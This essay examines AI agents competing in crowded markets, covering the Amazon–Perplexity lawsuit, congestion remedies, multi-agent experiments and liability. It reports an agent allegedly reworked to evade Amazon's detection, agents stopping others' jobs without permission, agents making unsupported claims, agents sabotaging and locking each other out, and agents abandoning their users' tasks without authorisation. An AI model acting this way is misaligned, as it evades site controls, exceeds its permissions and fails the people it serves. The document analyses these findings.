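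Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI company, shows how hard it is to keep outside agents away. Perplexity's Comet browser has an Assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. According to Retail Insight Network, Amazon says it detected the Assistant in August 2025 and objected, and that Perplexity then released new versions to avoid detection. IAPP reported in *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* that Amazon also suspended some customers' accounts but soon reversed the suspensions. In a letter that October, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of taking "affirmative steps to conceal its agentic activities", and it sued the next month.

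In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop the Assistant from shopping on Amazon. The appeals court suspended the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), and overturned it on 4 August. The Assistant sends pictures of the user's screen to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for using the site. Because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, the appeals judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win under federal or Californian anti-hacking law.

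The judges were also unconvinced by Amazon's security concerns, and wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice", as MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). But the law firm Cooley, in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), warns against reading too much into the decision, because it concerned a temporary order and the result might differ for a more independent agent or one that contacts Amazon's servers directly. Amazon could also still sue for breach of its terms of service.

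Amazon has since taken that route. The appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Amazon blocked Meta's agent, Muse, and filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Both moves rely on contract law, as Constantin explains in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use passwords without seeing them. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

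The ruling may make detection harder because it gives developers a legal reason to run agents through the user's own computer, where they look most like a person browsing. Amazon wants agents to identify themselves and to stay away from shops that don't want them. These demands work against each other, because an agent that identifies itself is easier for Amazon to keep out. Amazon's complaint about hidden agents would be stronger if it gave agents that identify themselves a way in, such as a separate entrance with a limit on requests. Shahidi and colleagues expect websites to build entrances like this. One of the paper's five co-authors, Andrey Fradkin, works for Amazon.

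### Which measures stop which race

Most of these measures do more about speed and crowding than about exaggeration.

| Measure | Priority in time | The other side's attention | The other side's beliefs about quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch auctions, deadlines and lotteries | Make a small lead worthless | Little effect | No effect |
| Fees per message | Little effect | Discourage messages with little chance of success | Paying shows some interest |
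| Caps per applicant | Little effect | Reduce the number of messages | Applying shows some interest |
| Caps per job | Make the race worse unless combined with a lottery | Reduce the number of messages | No effect |
| Preference signals | No effect | Direct it to keen applicants | Show interest but not ability |
| Clearinghouses | End the race | End the race to send more messages | Applicants can still exaggerate |
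| Proof of personhood | Limits extra places in the queue | Makes caps harder to evade | Shows only that a real person is there |
| Signed agent identification | Lets a site slow down particular agents | Lets a site limit particular agents | Shows whose software sent the message |
| One platform-provided agent for all | Makes users equally fast | Lets the platform limit messages | Evens out writing help |
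| Two-track screening and supervised tests | No effect | Reduce the number of reports to read | Make exaggeration less useful |

To help employers judge applicants' quality more accurately, a platform needs information that the applicants' agents can't generate. For example, a university could confirm a degree directly, or a former client could confirm that a job went well. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to combine verified credentials and reputations with identity checks. Beginners have little to verify, so this puts them at a disadvantage unless the platform also offers them a test.

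### When the platform profits from the race

Whether a platform wants less congestion depends partly on what it charges for. Suppose 100 applicants each apply for all 100 jobs on a site, and 63 of them are hired. The site then limits everyone to ten applications and introduces ranked signals, which raise the number of hires to 75, about the result these measures produce in Dani and colleagues' model. Applicants and employers benefit equally whichever way the site charges, but the effect on its income differs. If it charges employers $1 per application, its income falls from $10,000 to $1,000. If it charges $500 per hire, its income rises from $31,500 to $37,500.

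Shops have a similar choice about agents. Perplexity has accused Amazon of protecting the "pervasive advertising" it shows customers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Suppose a shop earns $3 in commission on each sale, plus $1 from advertisements if a person rather than an agent does the shopping. If the shop blocks agents and more than three-quarters of their users come back to shop for themselves, it makes more money. If fewer return, it loses more in commission than it gains from advertising. A dominant shop therefore has more reason to block agents than a small one, whose customers would go elsewhere. This could help explain why Amazon keeps agents out while many smaller sellers welcome them, though Amazon may also be worried about security, as it says.

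A platform may be unable to slow the race alone. If one job site limits applicants to ten applications a month, they can send the rest through other sites, and employers who advertise on all of them will notice little difference. Medical residencies are easier to reform because a shared application service can apply the same signalling rules to every programme in a specialty. Employers could do something similar by accepting applications only through one site, but each would worry about missing candidates who use another.

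Regulation is most useful where the platform sells the advantage that people are racing for, as stock exchanges do with speed, or where the losers can't easily leave. For shopping agents, a regulator could require a dominant platform to admit any outside agent that identifies itself and obeys the same limits as the platform's own agent. Shoppers could then choose an agent that works for them, and the platform could still remove one that steals passwords or floods the site. The hard part would be deciding which security requirements are necessary, since a platform could use unnecessary ones to keep competitors out.

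## What should developers and deployers of agents do differently?

A platform can only set rules for agents that use it, but the companies that make agents influence how they behave on every platform. These companies include developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the models, and deployers, such as a job site that offers applicants an agent built on one of those models. Both usually try to make an agent serve its principal as well as possible. In a crowded market, an agent can do this perfectly and still help make everyone worse off, including its principal.

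Tests of one agent at a time miss this harm. In the earlier example of 100 applicants, a developer testing the first agent that applied everywhere would call it a great success, because most of the harm appears only once other applicants have one too. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) warns that developers still test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon have to interact.

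### One agent each, or one for everyone

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured what happens when people who share a limited resource each have their own agent. The study covered 77 scenarios in four settings, using up to five recent models. In the first, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. In the second, four programmers needed to get corrections tested and added to a shared program before a deadline. In the third, patients sought urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. In the fourth, groups arranged a food order, a restaurant reservation or a trip.

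The study compared a single agent serving everyone with separate agents that could message each other. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 in the first three settings.

| Setting | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Shared program | Value of corrections added, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
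| Clinic | Urgent patients booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

In the fourth setting, one person in each group had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as separate agents did. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of cases it ordered before reading the message. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases with a check that blocked orders until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% without the check.

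Other failures came more from nobody taking charge. As groups sharing the computing budget grew from four people to sixteen, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents, by contrast, often stopped or shrank other people's jobs without permission, about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a developer that measured only total output would reward agents for it.

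The comparison favours the single agent, because it received every request directly while separate agents had to pass information on. When clinic patients gave all the facts in one call instead of several, the gap between the two setups shrank from 36 percentage points to 4 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. With stricter rules about booking urgent patients, Opus 5's separate agents succeeded 95% of the time, better than the single agent did without those rules.

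These people could also all benefit from a compromise, which buyers and sellers often can't. A single agent that set prices for every seller in a market would be running a cartel. The better lesson for developers is to test agents in groups. They could test an agent when 1%, half and all of the participants have it, and measure what happens to any participants without it. This is expensive. Running 74 of these scenarios once with separate Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Developers may also be reluctant to share unreleased agents with competitors. Hammond and colleagues suggest that governments could help coordinate joint tests, for example through their AI safety institutes.

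### Choosing how tough an agent should be

Sensible choices can produce a bad result even with only two agents. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a "preference selection game" in which principals first choose their agents' preferences, and the agents then bargain. Economists have long known that you can benefit from sending a negotiator who is less eager for a deal than you are. A person with exactly the right amount of stubbornness is hard to find, but a principal could set an AI agent's stubbornness directly.

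Suppose a used car is worth $9,000 to its owner and $10,000 to a buyer, so a sale creates $1,000 for them to share. Two gentle agents always settle at $9,500. A tough agent gets $800 of the $1,000 against a gentle one. Two tough agents settle at $9,500 half the time, and the other half neither gives way and there is no sale.

| | Buyer's agent is gentle | Buyer's agent is tough |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller's agent is gentle** | Each gains $500 | Seller gains $200, buyer $800 |
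| **Seller's agent is tough** | Seller gains $800, buyer $200 | Each expects $250 |

Each side does better with a tough agent, whatever the other side chooses. Both therefore choose tough agents, and each expects $250 instead of $500, so half the value of the sale is lost. If two tough agents agreed only 30% of the time, each side would expect just $150 and would do better to send a gentle agent against a tough one. Each principal would then want to commit to a tough agent first, so that the other would choose a gentle one.

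Agents don't yet seem to destroy many deals like this. They closed nearly every deal in the study of supply contracts, and instructions to bargain aggressively made no clear difference in Anthropic's trial. But principals have had little time to find out which settings work best for them. More capable models won't necessarily solve the problem, because, as Hammond and colleagues explain, even a very capable agent has to weigh better terms against the risk of no deal when it doesn't know the other side's limit. A developer that refused to sell tough agents would lose customers to a competitor that sold them, so restraint requires a common standard.

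### Which restraints can one developer afford?

Limits on how often an agent contacts people are the hardest measure for a developer to adopt alone. Suppose one developer supplies the agents of 60 of the 100 applicants and limits each to ten applications, while the other 40 applicants apply everywhere. Each of the developer's customers would have about two applications read instead of ten. So even a developer with most of the market needs its competitors or the platform to impose the same limit.

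OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, tells agents to favour approaches that disrupt users and non-users as little as possible. It lists sending emails among the side effects to limit. The principle is sensible, but a job seeker's agent can't tell from it whether 100 applications are too many.

Developers give up less by making agents honest towards the other side, at least when people can recognise an honest agent. In *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks the model to be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. The model should basically never lie to anyone, though it may withhold information. A buyer's agent could therefore refuse to reveal the most the buyer would pay but couldn't invent a cheaper offer from another shop. OpenAI lists deception among the high-risk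 activities that agents must avoid unless the applicable instructions explicitly authorise it. On its own, that rule seems to give a principal more room to bluff.

An agent that never bluffs gives up some money on each deal, but sellers may deal with it more readily and spend less time checking its claims. That advantage depends on sellers knowing whose agent it is, so a policy of never bluffing works better alongside a common identification standard. It also depends on agents following the policy. In the group bookings studied by Paliskara and colleagues, Opus 5 agents made at least one unsupported claim about a person in 58% of runs, as judged by another copy of Opus 5. Some of these claims may have been mistakes, but a mistaken claim can mislead a seller just as a bluff can.

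Disclosing that it is an AI can hurt an agent's user, because some recruiters prefer letters written without AI and some shops block agents. Anthropic forbids Claude to deny being an AI to a user who sincerely asks. That rule protects the user, who may not be the person on the other side of a deal, but the general ban on lying should cover a direct question from either. Answering truthfully when asked is a much weaker duty than disclosing in every message. A developer that required disclosure in every message would put its own users at a disadvantage unless competitors did the same.

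Developers don't need an agreement with each other to make their agents harder to manipulate, because doing so helps their own customers. OpenAI and Anthropic both tell their models to treat instructions found on web pages as information, not as orders. Ordinary lies are harder to deal with. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody warned the agent, but it could catch the liar by comparing reports. Claude Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy as the lies became more frequent, while Sonnet models fell to about 62%. Competition should push developers to improve here, as long as customers can see which agents are easy to fool.

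How often an agent should check with its user depends on the market. OpenAI wants agent and user to agree in advance on what the agent may do, how much it may spend and when it must stop and ask. It also warns that people who have to confirm every trivial step may start approving everything automatically. ChatGPT Wallet, introduced in November (OpenAI, *Release notes*, 2026), has the user review the shop, items and total before the agent pays. This takes little effort when buying a sweater, but in a ticket sale that lasts two minutes, or a market where the first offer usually wins, an agent that waits for approval will lose. Deadlines and lotteries let an agent wait without losing its chance, so developers have a reason to support them.

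### Many copies of one model

Copies of a model may all make the same decision in situations where people would often choose differently. In one experiment by Anthropic, 18 of 30 agents working on a game chose the same name for their version of the code. In another, agents flooded a shared job queue with requests, and one run had 2.4 million requests but only 117 accepted jobs.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows how agents can waste resources even when nobody gains from it. Nine agents chose between two services without seeing each other's choices. Service A could complete six jobs and service B could complete two. All the agents saw evidence that A was working, and in all 24 runs of one version, every agent chose A. Six jobs succeeded, three failed and B went unused. Any one of the agents would have done better by choosing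 B. If each had chosen A with a probability of 75%, they would have completed about 7.4 jobs on average. A developer can add this kind of randomness without putting its own users at a disadvantage, so it doesn't have to wait for a common standard, though it does need to know roughly how many jobs each service can handle.

Similarity could also help agents cooperate. Hammond and colleagues describe the argument that an agent facing a copy of itself should expect the copy to make the same choice. If applicants' agents all reasoned this way, each might send only ten applications, expecting the others to do the same. But sellers' agents could use the same reasoning to keep prices high. Similar agents also don't always cooperate. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, they settled on the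 same strategy and all betrayed each other at the same time.

Using several models would make such failures less likely to spread. Hadfield and Koh point out that mistakes shared by many copies of a model don't cancel out across a market the way independent mistakes tend to. A deployer can't do much about this alone, because it may not know which models its competitors use. Hammond and colleagues suggest public records of which products depend on which models, so that regulators could at least see where one fault would affect many firms.

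### Unequal access to strong agents

Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that access to AI was not much more unequal than access to other online subscriptions. But they expected the gap to widen as models did more computing for each task, because people could then get better results by paying for more computing. A landlord with 500 flats can spread the cost of an excellent negotiating agent over 500 leases, while each tenant has to pay for one to negotiate a single lease.

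Developers have mixed motives because selling a stronger agent to landlords creates demand for the same agent among tenants, even though much of the advantage cancels out if both sides buy it. Developers could at least tell customers which model is acting for them and how its results compare with those of a stronger one, since people in Anthropic's trial barely noticed when they had the weaker agent. This disclosure would make deals fairer only for those who can afford to upgrade. Governments could subsidise access for the rest, or platforms could give both sides the same agent.

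### Should an agent be loyal only to its user?

Many of these proposals ask an agent to hold back for the sake of people it doesn't represent. One objection is that an agent should serve its user and leave fairness to the market's rules, as a lawyer argues for one client and relies on the court to hear the other side. If the agent may also weigh the interests of shops, employers and other users, its developer decides how much each of them counts, and users can't easily check what the agent did for them.

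In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) make a related case for agents that users control. They fear that agents run by dominant platforms would increase surveillance and make it harder for people to leave those platforms. Besides agents loyal to their users, they call for open safety standards and market regulation.

An experiment by Anthropic supports both sides of this argument. Anthropic gave three copies of a model the same program to rewrite, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The agents sabotaged one another's work, and some locked the others out. Agents that pursued their instructions regardless of the consequences clearly did harm. But in several runs with Mythos 5, the agents held a contest to decide which language to use, and the losers gave up the task their users had set. This was more peaceful,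 but nothing in their instructions allowed it. They could have stopped and asked, as agents did in many of the other runs that ended in a truce.

The loyalty view seems right about an agent's goals but too permissive about its methods. A buyer's agent should try to get a low price, and it can do so without lying or breaking into anyone's account. The view is also right that platforms are better placed than individual developers to limit crowding, but many contacts don't go through a platform. If a thousand agents phone the same restaurant for a table on Saturday, the only limits on their calls are the ones their developers built in.

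### Who is liable when an agent breaks the rules?

Suppose a job seeker tells an agent to find work, and the agent opens five accounts on a site that allows one. The job seeker probably agreed to the site's terms, so the site's most obvious claim is against the job seeker. The site is more likely to close the accounts than to sue. Amazon briefly closed some customers' accounts during its dispute with Perplexity. The user can therefore be penalized for a decision that the developer made.

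The job seeker might reply that they never asked for five accounts. Hadfield and Koh explain that when one person acts for another, the law normally holds the principal responsible only for what the agent had real or apparent authority to do. It is unclear how much authority "find me a job" gives to software. The appeals court's ruling for Perplexity makes it harder to hold some developers liable under anti-hacking law, though Amazon's contract claim could show whether a developer can be liable for breaking a site's terms.

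Deployers may carry more of the risk than they realise. Anthropic says that businesses building on Claude take on responsibility for its appropriate use when they accept the company's policies. That may settle responsibility between Anthropic and the deployer, but the job site never agreed to this arrangement and could still pursue either of them.

Liability is even harder to assign when nobody intended the harm. Hammond and colleagues note that liability often depends on whether someone failed to take reasonable care, and that courts have said little about what users and developers should expect from agents. If neither could reasonably have foreseen the harm, nobody may be liable. Hadfield and Koh discuss registering every agent to a person or company that is responsible for everything it does, or making agents legal persons with assets that a court could seize. Registration seems the better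 starting point, because a developer could give an agent with legal personhood very few assets, leaving its victims little to collect.

Registering agents would identify who sent each of the thousand that phoned the restaurant, but each call would still be reasonable on its own. The developer is better placed than any caller to predict the rush, and experiments with groups of agents make it harder to argue that the rush was unforeseeable.
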